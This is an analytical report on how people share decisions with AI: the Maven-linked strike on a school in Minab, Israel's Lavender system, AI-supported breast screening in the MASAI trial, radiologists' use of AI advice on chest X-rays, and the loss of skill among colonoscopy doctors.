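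These rules apply only loosely to Maven. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. Maven suggests targets but fires nothing, and a cruise missile flies to coordinates that people have approved. One could treat the two together as a semi-autonomous weapon, which engages only targets that an operator has selected. Even then, the policy sets no minimum time for a review and no limit on the age of the evidence, so it is unclear whether a one-minute look at a ten-year-old label is enough. The UN talks also leave out such software. Their definition covers only systems that both select and strike a target, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

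### How a school stayed on the target list

Satellite images from 2013 show the Minab school building inside a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces with a naval base there. The New York Times (2026) found that a fence went up between the building and the base sometime from 2013 to 2016. By 2018 the walls were brightly painted, and the yard had a football pitch and playground markings. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* also describes the school's own website.

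The official American target database still listed the school building as a naval facility. According to a Los Angeles Times investigation relayed by The Decoder, an analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019 and flagged them in a digital intelligence tool. That tool had no link to the database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry. The database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual input. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, and the US Government Accountability Office had reported long-standing deficiencies in 2020.

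In the weeks before the war, planners added hundreds of locations to the target lists, more than reviewers could easily check, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI* (2026). Three people told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform showed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". They believed this contributed directly to the strike, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

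Albergotti's sources say that human reviewers normally check targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike and can ask for software to compare old and new satellite images. Nobody has established publicly whether anyone asked for that comparison or for the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a campaign.

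US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, then used target coordinates based on outdated data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. The approval is the least documented step. Under military doctrine, a commander approves each target, but the Pentagon has not said who approved this one, what that person saw, or how long the decision took. In March, people who knew about the investigation told The New York Times that investigators still had to establish who had failed to verify the data.

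On the morning of the strike, the school told parents that it was closing because war had begun, and many had half an hour or less to collect their children. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that a teacher who survived put the first missile at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, although the provincial governor gave a time of around 10:45. ProPublica cites a video, authenticated by the research group Bellingcat, of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking next to the school. The United States is the only party to the war known to have Tomahawks.

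Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In April, the prosecutor of Minab County replaced an earlier figure of 168 with a total of 156, including 120 pupils, 26 teachers and an unborn child. Michigan Public (2026) reported at least 165 deaths and The Philadelphia Inquirer at least 175. The highest figure, 168 children and 14 teachers, comes from Iranian state media, as reported by The New Arab. The 168 is probably the early total for all the dead, misreported as a count of children. The Airwars and prosecutor's counts are the most trustworthy because both rest on identified victims, and they nearly agree.

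The Pentagon has released very little information. It opened a formal investigation in March, after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an official who spoke anonymously to Michigan Public's reporters. In May the head of Central Command said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). By June, according to Airwars, the United States had said publicly that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the IRGC base but had not admitted harming civilians. An official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

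Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings in July. O'Connor writes that the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November. Most of what the public knows about the cause therefore comes from anonymous officials, some of whom may have reason to shift the blame.

### Whether people or the pace was at fault

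Albergotti concluded in March that people, not AI, had caused the disaster. Former military officers and others familiar with the bombing campaign told him that the military used AI mostly to identify unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound had probably been on a list that people compiled over decades. Analysts had missed the changes on the ground or failed to record them where it mattered. Albergotti thinks software would have been less likely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have turned up the school.

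Jack Shanahan, a retired general who first led Project Maven, also blames people. He told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. The dates support this explanation, because reviewers missed the false entry several times, probably including times when nobody was in a hurry.

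Bloomberg's September 2026 investigation put more weight on the pace of the war. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a newsletter openly hostile to the Trump administration, summarises it. Officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review said the causes included over-reliance on AI, outdated intelligence and staff cuts. Maven had cut the time needed to build and vet target lists from hours to minutes. It did not flag stale or inconsistent intelligence about Minab, although some people at Central Command expected it to.

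Meanwhile, the Pentagon had cut about 90% of the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

At 1,000 targets a day, a single chain of reviewers working without a break would have about 86 seconds for each target. Giving each one 30 minutes would take 500 hours of review, so finishing in 24 hours would take about 21 chains working in parallel. With eight-hour shifts, the military would need 63 teams that can read satellite images and get legal advice.

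But the reviewers could have spread the same work over the 48 hours before the war, which would have required only 11 chains. The 13,000 targets of the first month would have needed about ten chains, again at 30 minutes per target. A large military can provide that many reviewers, so the number of targets alone did not make checking impossible. The staff cuts and the ignored warnings seem more important. Maven saved the Pentagon a great deal of planning time, but the Pentagon apparently used little of it to check targets.

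The two explanations are compatible. People created the false entry and left it in place, and fast planning with few reviewers removed a late chance to catch it. CNN's anonymous sources describe warnings that officials ignored, while Bloomberg's describe staff who waited for a warning from Maven that never came. Both accounts could be right if one system warned about old data in general and Maven did not detect that this entry conflicted with other evidence. The two problems need different remedies. Officials who ignore warnings need discipline or more time, but staff who treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety are showing automation bias, and they need to know what the software does not check.

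Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, however, it added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. Palantir's position may fairly describe what it had sold. But if some of the staff thought Maven was checking the intelligence while Palantir thought the staff were doing it, each was relying on the other for the check.

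Some targeting experts want to go further and have software compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps. That might well have flagged the school. It would also produce many more warnings, and someone would need the time to read them and the authority to delay a strike.

### Civilian deaths in Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi has tried to assess Maven's effect on civilians across many strikes, in an analysis that Airwars and The Intercept published in November 2026. He compares Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after December 2017, when, according to the journalist Katrina Manson, Maven's computer vision arrived at an air base in Somalia that US special forces used. Bot Mutiny gives the counts below, and the last row is calculated by dividing them.

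| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The larger number of strikes accounts for most of the increase in civilian deaths. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which explains 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 reflect a higher rate of deaths per strike, but with numbers this small, a few unusually deadly strikes could produce that difference.

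The comparison cannot show that Maven caused either change. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Shabibi himself considers it almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw firm conclusions. Earlier in 2017, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that rule and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Strikes surged that spring, months before Maven arrived, so the count would probably have risen without it.

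The records have gaps as well. Much of the information from before 2019 came from the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British news organisation, and Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* warns that incidents are increasingly hard to attribute to one country. A stronger study would compare areas with and without Maven under the same rules of engagement, but outsiders do not have the data.

Shabibi more modestly concludes that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that the technology reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That seems right for Somalia. Palantir answered that Maven's technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but this general statement does not show how deaths per strike changed.

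Better perception can also lead to a worse decision. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and took off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. Whether or not his account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander also needed to know who was in it and whether it threatened the raid.

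The military may be unable to study such cases. Airwars (2026) and The Independent investigated the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student whom a US strike killed in Iraq in February 2024. A senior official had said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. But a spokesperson told the investigators that it had "no way of knowing" whether the military used AI in specific strikes. Without a record of which strikes used AI, nobody can count how often the software was wrong or how often people overruled it.

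### Lavender and the 20-second review

The most detailed public account of how long people spend reviewing a machine's suggestions is an April 2024 article by the journalist Yuval Abraham in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that the army had used a system called Lavender in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Lavender scored residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people.

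One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, and adding nothing except a stamp of approval. Often the officers checked only that the target was a man. They said the army had approved this use of Lavender after staff examined a sample of several hundred names and found it right about 90% of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were there by mistake. Reviewing every name would take one officer about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or 18,500 hours at half an hour each.

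The Guardian published testimony from the same officers on the same day. Abraham had shared it with the newspaper in advance, so its article adds detail but does not independently confirm his reporting. One officer it quoted defended the system, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He may have been right to trust it more than a grieving soldier, but an officer with enough time and some distance from the fighting might have done better than either.

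The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts must independently examine each target and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own directives. Officers under pressure could ignore such a rule, so the denial and the testimony conflict less than they first appear to. Logs of how long reviews took and how often reviewers rejected a name would do much to show whether officers followed the rule, but the military has not published any.

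The officer's figure of 20 seconds is a recollection of actual practice, while the 86 seconds for the Iran war is an average for a single hypothetical review chain, so comparing them does not show that American reviewers were four times as careful.

### Whether the label already contains the judgement

A deeper objection to giving perception to machines and ethical judgement to people is that labelling a building a "military objective" is a legal and moral conclusion, even though it can look like a report of fact when software does it. Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The United States has not ratified the protocol but uses a similar definition. To apply the label,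 someone has to judge how much of a contribution and what kind of advantage are enough.

Philosophers use the term "thick concept" for a word that both describes and evaluates, such as "cruel". If "military objective" is a thick concept, whoever applies the label has already made much of the moral decision, and a commander who merely accepts it adds little moral judgement.

Lavender is good evidence for the objection. A source who had worked with the team that trained it told Abraham that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data. Whether an army may treat a civil defence worker under a Hamas-run government as a militant is a legal and moral question, and the trainers answered it when they chose their examples. An officer who then spent 20 seconds checking that the target was a man could not change their answer. The army made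 another moral decision when it set Lavender's threshold score for putting a person on the list.

The Minab strike fits the objection less well. Albergotti's military sources say that officials would have taken the site off the list if they had recognised it as a school, so the people involved apparently agreed about values but were mistaken about what the site was. The label still helped to preserve the error, because later users of the database saw a naval facility in a listing that looked current, although the images behind it were years old.

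Designers can partly meet the objection by having the software report plainer facts. It could report that a wall and a separate entrance appeared by 2016, that the yard has playground markings, that a school's website lists this location, and that the newest image on file is seven years old. People who disagree deeply about the ethics of war could still agree on these facts. A commander would then decide what the facts imply.

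People still have to make value judgements when they choose which features the software reports and what confidence level it needs to report a playground. Additional Protocol I contains a similar judgement. If attackers are in doubt, it requires them to presume that a school is civilian, which treats bombing a school as a worse mistake than sparing a barracks. But lawyers and commanders can debate such rules openly and in advance, whereas Lavender's trainers put their judgements into a dataset that reviewers were unlikely to see.

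The method works better for buildings than for people. A satellite can photograph a playground, but analysts have to infer membership of an armed group from phone records and contacts whose meaning is disputed. The method is also slower, even for buildings. A commander can approve a one-word label in seconds but needs minutes to weigh several dated observations, so an army that wants to use the method on 1,000 targets a day has to hire many more reviewers or strike fewer targets.

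## Breast screening in Sweden and a chest X-ray experiment

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer, like the staff who review bombing targets, look through thousands of images, only a few of which matter. But in screening, researchers eventually find out which women had cancer, so they can count the mistakes. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial in south-western Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to ordinary screening or a centaur system.

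In ordinary European screening, two radiologists read every mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) because a single reader misses more cancers, but many countries are short of radiologists. MASAI tested whether software could identify which mammograms most need a second reader.

### How MASAI divided the work

The procedure, as Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe it in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, had four steps:

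1. A program called Transpara gives each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Its manufacturer calibrated the scale to put about a tenth of examinations at each score.
2. Examinations with scores of 1 to 9 go to one radiologist. Those with a score of 10 go to two, and the second can see the first one's opinion.
3. The radiologist, who knows the score, reads the images. For scores of 8 and above, the radiologist then switches on marks that show where the software found something suspicious.
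4. The radiologist clears the woman, recalls her for more tests, or refers a difficult case to a meeting where two radiologists decide together.

The researchers deliberately showed readers the score first, although this invites automation bias. They hoped readers would raise fewer false alarms if they knew a case was low-risk, and miss fewer cancers if they knew it was high-risk. The score was very informative. Among the first 40,000 women screened with AI, radiologists found cancer in one in 14 of those with a score of 10, but in only about one in 5,000 of those with scores of 1 to 7.

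The software also flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm, but they recalled only 38.9% of them over the whole trial, according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. They were clearly not approving the machine's output automatically, the way some of the Israeli officers who used Lavender said they had. Some of the women the radiologists cleared may have had cancer.

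### What the trial found

The results below come from Hernström and colleagues and from the final analysis, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026).

| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
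| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled without having cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

An interval cancer is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whom radiologists did not recall. Radiologists using AI found more cancers than those working without it, raised about as many false alarms and did 44% less reading.

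The higher sensitivity comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. The rates in the table correspond to about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. With 93 interval cancers, the AI group's sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

In all, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. The women were randomly assigned to the groups, so their underlying risk should have been about the same. AI probably brought some diagnoses forward, which can save lives. It may also have led radiologists to find growths that would never have caused harm, so that some women were treated unnecessarily. Hernström and colleagues found the types of cancer somewhat reassuring. Most of the additional ones were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and the low-grade, non-invasive growths that are most likely to be harmless did not increase.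 Fewer cancers in the AI group in later screening rounds would be better evidence that early detection explains the difference.

MASAI shows that this centaur system did better than two radiologists at finding cancers. The trial had no group in which the software worked alone, so it cannot establish complementarity, which requires the team to do better than the software as well.

### Why the trial does not establish a 12% reduction

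The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI to the rate without it was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The counts were 82 and 93, a gap of 11, and chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 13 between counts this small. AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, presents the lower rate as an effect of AI.

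The trial's main purpose was to rule out serious harm. Before it began, the researchers decided to accept at most 20% more interval cancers in return for less reading. The upper end of the confidence interval, 18% more, is just below that margin, so AI-supported screening was "non-inferior". Their secondary hypothesis was that it was better, but showing that would have required the whole confidence interval to lie below 1. In *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), an expert panel likewise calls the 12% reduction nonsignificant but still expects AI to have a role in screening. AI may well prevent some interval cancers, but the trial was too small to establish whether it does.

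The 20% margin was an ethical judgement about how many missed cancers to accept in exchange for saving work. At the ordinary group's rate, it allowed up to 35 more interval cancers per 100,000 women. The researchers chose it before any radiologist in the trial read an image. An ethics authority approved the study, and women could opt out, though only 172 did.

### Radiologists who misused good advice

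In an experiment with chest X-rays, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that radiologists gained nothing on average from AI (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026, first released in 2023). (Nikhil Agarwal is a different economist from Ajay Agrawal, who helped develop the model of prediction and judgement.) The software, CheXpert, dates from 2019, so its accuracy is no guide to that of current products, but people may still make the same mistakes with newer ones.

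The experiment involved 227 professional radiologists and 324 past cases from Stanford's hospitals. Radiologists saw each X-ray either alone or with the AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. Most read 60 cases, 15 under each condition. A smaller group read each of their cases under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget earlier answers. Another small group read 50 cases first without the AI and then with it.

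Many lung conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy by comparing the answers with the average opinion of five chest specialists. MASAI instead relied on tissue samples and a cancer registry.

The software alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. An ideal combination of its probabilities with a radiologist's own would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When radiologists saw the software's probabilities, they moved their estimates towards them, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing the probabilities improved accuracy when the software gave a condition a very low probability, and reduced it when the probability was intermediate. Radiologists were more accurate when they had the clinical history, which the software was not given.

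To explain this, the economists described how a radiologist combines the two opinions. They used odds, which are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease:

log(final odds) = b × log(AI's likelihood ratio) + d × log(own odds)

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the AI's output is when the disease is present than when it is absent. In an ideal combination, the weights b and d are both 1, and the ratio counts only what the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows. The radiologists' estimated weights were 0.26 for the AI and 0.88 for their own opinion. They also treated the AI's evidence as entirely new, although it came from the same X-ray they had looked at.

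Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 25%, and the AI's output is four times as likely if the disease is present. With the estimated weights, she ends up at about 35%. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, she should have gone to 57%, so she has moved too little. If the AI has only reacted to a shadow that she had already considered, she should have stayed at 25%. The radiologists typically treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which implies a decision threshold of 33%. In the second case, her estimate of 35% would lead her to order a follow-up that she should not. The Patriot operators at Karbala made a similar mistake when they treated two reports with the same cause as confirming each other.

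### Dividing by case instead of by step

A centaur system can divide work by step, so that the machine estimates and a person decides in every case. It can also divide work by case, so that some cases go entirely to the machine and others entirely to a person. Agarwal and colleagues used their data to work out which cases should go to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the AI's estimate.

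The best rule rarely combined the AI with a radiologist. When the AI was confident that a condition was absent, it did better alone than with a radiologist, who gave its opinion too little weight. When the AI was unsure, a radiologist did better without seeing its misleading estimate. Radiologists were also no faster with the AI.

The best rule also depends on how bad a missed diagnosis is. The economists counted each case a radiologist read as costing $10. If a miss cost less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it cost far more, radiologists should be involved in about half the cases, mostly without seeing the AI's estimate. Compared with having an unaided radiologist read every case, the most accurate version of the rule reduced the harm from errors and saved $4.90 per case. People would still make the ethical judgement under this rule, but they would do so once, by setting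 the cost of a miss, instead of for each patient.

The calculation covers one condition at a time, but a radiologist usually checks an X-ray for many. If someone has to open the image anyway, handing one question to the AI saves little. The rule also exists only because people combine the evidence badly. If they reasoned ideally, radiologists with AI would handle many more cases, so better training might change the rule. Choosing whom to train is hard, because neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted who would benefit from the AI.

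Later research mostly supports dividing work by case. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) reports an online fact-checking experiment in which people again gave AI too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own evidence. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction, though showing the prediction added a negligible benefit. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) shows theoretically how the overlap between the person's and the machine's knowledge affects whether advice helps or harms.

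MASAI divided the work by step and still did well. One reason may be that its radiologists had longer to learn. Those in the X-ray experiment saw 50 examples before starting, while those in MASAI read for up to 20 months and could find out which of the women they recalled had cancer. In the first 80,000 women, radiologists with AI found 20% more cancers than those without it. Subtracting those women from the final totals leaves about 13,000 in each group, with 94 cancers found with AI and 59 without, a gain of more than half. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had got used to the software and trusted it more, though chance could explain much of the change.

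Even in MASAI, dividing the cases more strictly between software and radiologists might have saved much more work. Of the first 40,000 women in the AI group, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six cancers among them. At the rate Lång and colleagues assume, 50 examinations an hour, radiologists spent about 100 hours reading for each cancer found. If the software had cleared these women without a radiologist, the programme would have missed six of the 244 cancers it detected and avoided about two thirds of its remaining reading.

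Whether that would be acceptable is a question of values, and radiologists could have spent the time saved on patients who need them more. But some women with low scores had reported a lump or another symptom, information the software did not have. A programme that automated these cases would need another way to find those women.

Another design, used in the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, prevents the double counting by hiding the AI's result from radiologists while they read. If the AI's score was high enough, the case went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, this did better than conventional double reading, but it saves less work because it keeps both human readers.

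### How doctors' trust changes in practice

Outside experiments, doctors' use of AI can change a great deal over time. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed 389 radiologists at an American health system who read 117,063 scans for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI software flagged in its first year of use, but only 12% in its second.

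The radiologists may have learnt that the software was usually right, or they may have stopped checking properly. Death rates among patients stayed about the same, which is mildly reassuring, but they are too crude a measure to show which explanation is right. Even after five years, some radiologists rejected half of the flagged clots, while others accepted nearly all. To tell good judgement from automation bias, the hospital would need independent experts to re-read a sample of the scans without seeing the software's output.

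### When the model or the patients change

The share of examinations that score 10 varies between screening programmes. In MASAI, 7.2% of women in the AI group received a 10. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* that the same version of Transpara gave that score to 10.1% of examinations in Norway. The Norwegian women were aged 50 to 69, while MASAI started at 40, and the X-ray machines came from different manufacturers. A Norwegian clinic that copied MASAI's rule would have sent a 40% larger share of its examinations to a second reader than MASAI did. A hospital that replaces its X-ray machines could see a similar shift even if it keeps the same threshold.

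Software updates also change the AI's scores. Larsen and colleagues ran version 1.7, which MASAI used, and the newer version 2.1 on 117,709 past examinations. Among cancers that radiologists had found at screening, the share given a score of 10 rose from 87.1% with version 1.7 to 93.5% with version 2.1. The newer version also gave that score to 5% more examinations overall, so it would lead to more second readings.

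Scores changed in both directions, which the average doesn't show. Among cancers found at screening, 58 rose to a score of 10 and 11 fell below it. Radiologists had considered three of those 11 at least moderately suspicious. Among interval cancers, 23 rose to 10 and 24 fell below it, so the number scoring 10 barely changed, although almost a quarter of interval cancers moved into or out of that score.

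A radiologist who has learnt when to distrust the old version has to learn this again for the new one. The new version seems better at recognising asymmetric tissue, for example, so a radiologist used to compensating for the old version's weakness there may overrule it too often. She may also trust it on a kind of tumour that only the old version caught. Cramton and Stephen could test a new chess engine in an evening, but a radiologist who finds a few cancers a month needs much longer.

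Version 2.1 became available in December 2024, more than a year before MASAI's final results appeared, so a hospital that buys the software now cannot rely on the trial alone. Lång and colleagues planned to keep the trial's mammograms so that researchers could run later versions on them. That would show how the scores change, but not how radiologists respond to the new scores.

Hospitals also have to monitor the results of their own screening. A hospital that screens 25,000 women a year would expect about 39 interval cancers at MASAI's rate, and chance alone could easily move that number up or down by 12. The hospital could not reliably detect a 20% rise in interval cancers in a single year, and it would have to wait two years for the count. Staff can check other figures sooner, such as the share of women with each score and the share recalled. The MASAI team watched for a fall in the recall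 rate, which could have meant that readers were missing cancers.

### Requirements, costs and liability

Regulators put most of the formal duties on manufacturers. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must clear such software before sale, and most of the tools it has cleared support doctors instead of working alone. A manufacturer can agree a plan for future updates with the FDA in advance, so it need not seek clearance for each one. European law requires manufacturers to keep collecting safety data after a sale. A clinic cannot learn from these rules how its own radiologists will respond to a new version. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, advised them to test AI tools locally and keep monitoring them, but this guidance is voluntary.

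In Sweden, the regions that run health care would pay for the software, mostly from taxes. In MASAI, the software saved about 0.9 readings per woman. At 50 readings an hour, that is 66 seconds of a radiologist's time. If an hour costs €100 (an invented figure), the saving is about €1.80 per woman. For reading time alone to cover the cost, the licence, monitoring and retraining would together have to cost less than that. Finding cancers earlier could also save money on treatment, while treating harmless growths would add to the cost. Hernström and colleagues wrote in 2025 that studies of the full costs were under way.

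In MASAI's system, a radiologist makes the final decision for every woman. Lång and colleagues call this a practical way to meet existing legal requirements, whereas software that reads mammograms alone faces legal uncertainty. In the United States, a patient with a missed cancer usually has to prove that someone was negligent to get compensation, and the radiologist who cleared her is the obvious person to sue. In Sweden, she can claim from the care provider's insurance without proving negligence. The insurer asks whether an experienced specialist would have made the diagnosis.

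The radiologist in MASAI had far more control than a Patriot crew, because she could study the image, recall the woman or ask for a joint discussion. But she could still become a moral crumple zone. When the software gives a low score, the programme removes the second reader who might have caught her mistake. If she dismisses a warning about what proves to be a tumour, the record of it may make her look careless, even though most such warnings are false alarms. In earlier studies, 20% to 30% of interval cancers looked highly suspicious when doctors went back to the previous mammogram, which would be about 16 to 25 of the 82 interval cancers in MASAI's AI group.

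If software cleared low-risk women without a radiologist, no radiologist would have seen the image of a woman whose cancer it missed. The hospital or the manufacturer would have to take responsibility for the missed cancer, and they would need to agree on who pays before the first such case occurs.

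## Colonoscopy and the loss of human skill

The MASAI trial measured how well radiologists read mammograms with AI, but not whether they could still read them as well without it. The first clinical evidence on whether using AI affects doctors' unaided skill came from colonoscopy, an examination of the large bowel with a camera. In 2025, researchers reported that experienced doctors at four Polish clinics found precancerous growths in fewer patients when working without AI after they had begun using it for other patients.

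### What the software does and what the doctor does

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible tube with a camera to the far end of the bowel, then spends about ten minutes withdrawing it while looking for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, so the doctor removes them. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) describes software that helps the doctor find polyps. The software receives the live camera picture, and a neural network that has learnt the shape and structure of polyps draws a green box around anything suspicious.

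Doctors miss some polyps because the camera never shows them, and others because they don't recognise them on the screen. AI can help only with polyps on the screen, so what it detects depends on how well the doctor steers the camera to show the whole bowel wall. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice*, doctors who usually found few adenomas gained almost nothing from AI, perhaps because they inspected the wall less carefully. However, that group had only two doctors.

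The doctor also decides whether a box marks a real polyp and whether to remove it. According to the review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, doctors who use AI remove 11% to 39% more polyps that have no potential to become cancer. Each removal carries a small risk and requires laboratory work.

### The fall in detection at four Polish clinics

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on 19 doctors who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 as part of a trial that switched the software on or off automatically by date. This let the researchers compare examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. They excluded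 the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the introduction, while doctors got used to the software.

The Polish study used the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma or cancer. Patients of doctors with high rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later, and guidelines recommend a rate of at least 25%. But a doctor who finds only one of a patient's four adenomas gets the same credit as one who finds all four. The rate also depends heavily on the patients. In the Polish data it was 35.6% for people aged 60 or over and 14.8% for younger people.

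| | Examinations | With an adenoma or cancer | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, software off | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, software on | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), from 28.4% before the doctors had AI to 22.4% afterwards. In the later period, the same doctors detected more with AI (25.3%) than without it, but still less than they had before they had it. If AI caused the fall, comparing only the later results exaggerates its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials did this, because doctors in them worked both with and without AI.

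A large American study avoids this problem. Researchers compared 42 randomly selected veterans' facilities that had received AI with 97 control facilities, across more than 334,000 colonoscopies (Calafiore, 2026, *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*). Adenoma detection rose with AI among doctors of every skill level. AI can therefore raise detection while it is on, even if it weakens doctors' ability to work without it.

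### Whether AI caused the fall

The clinics changed in other ways at the same time. On 1 January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the clinics to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that tired or hurried doctors might find fewer adenomas. The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent withdrawing the camera, which would have helped to test this.

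The patients changed too. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, while the share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which would raise it. After adjusting for age group and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower. But they did not know the reason for the colonoscopy in more than a third of the patients, so they could not fully adjust for differences in risk.

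The results with the software on are another reason for doubt. In an earlier trial, this software had raised detection by about a fifth. If nothing else had changed, detection with AI should have been about 34%, but it was 25.3%. Software often helps less in routine practice than in trials, but something may also have lowered detection whether or not the AI was on. Doctors who had come to rely on AI may have inspected less carefully, but it is also possible that clinics were busier or that patients had fewer adenomas.

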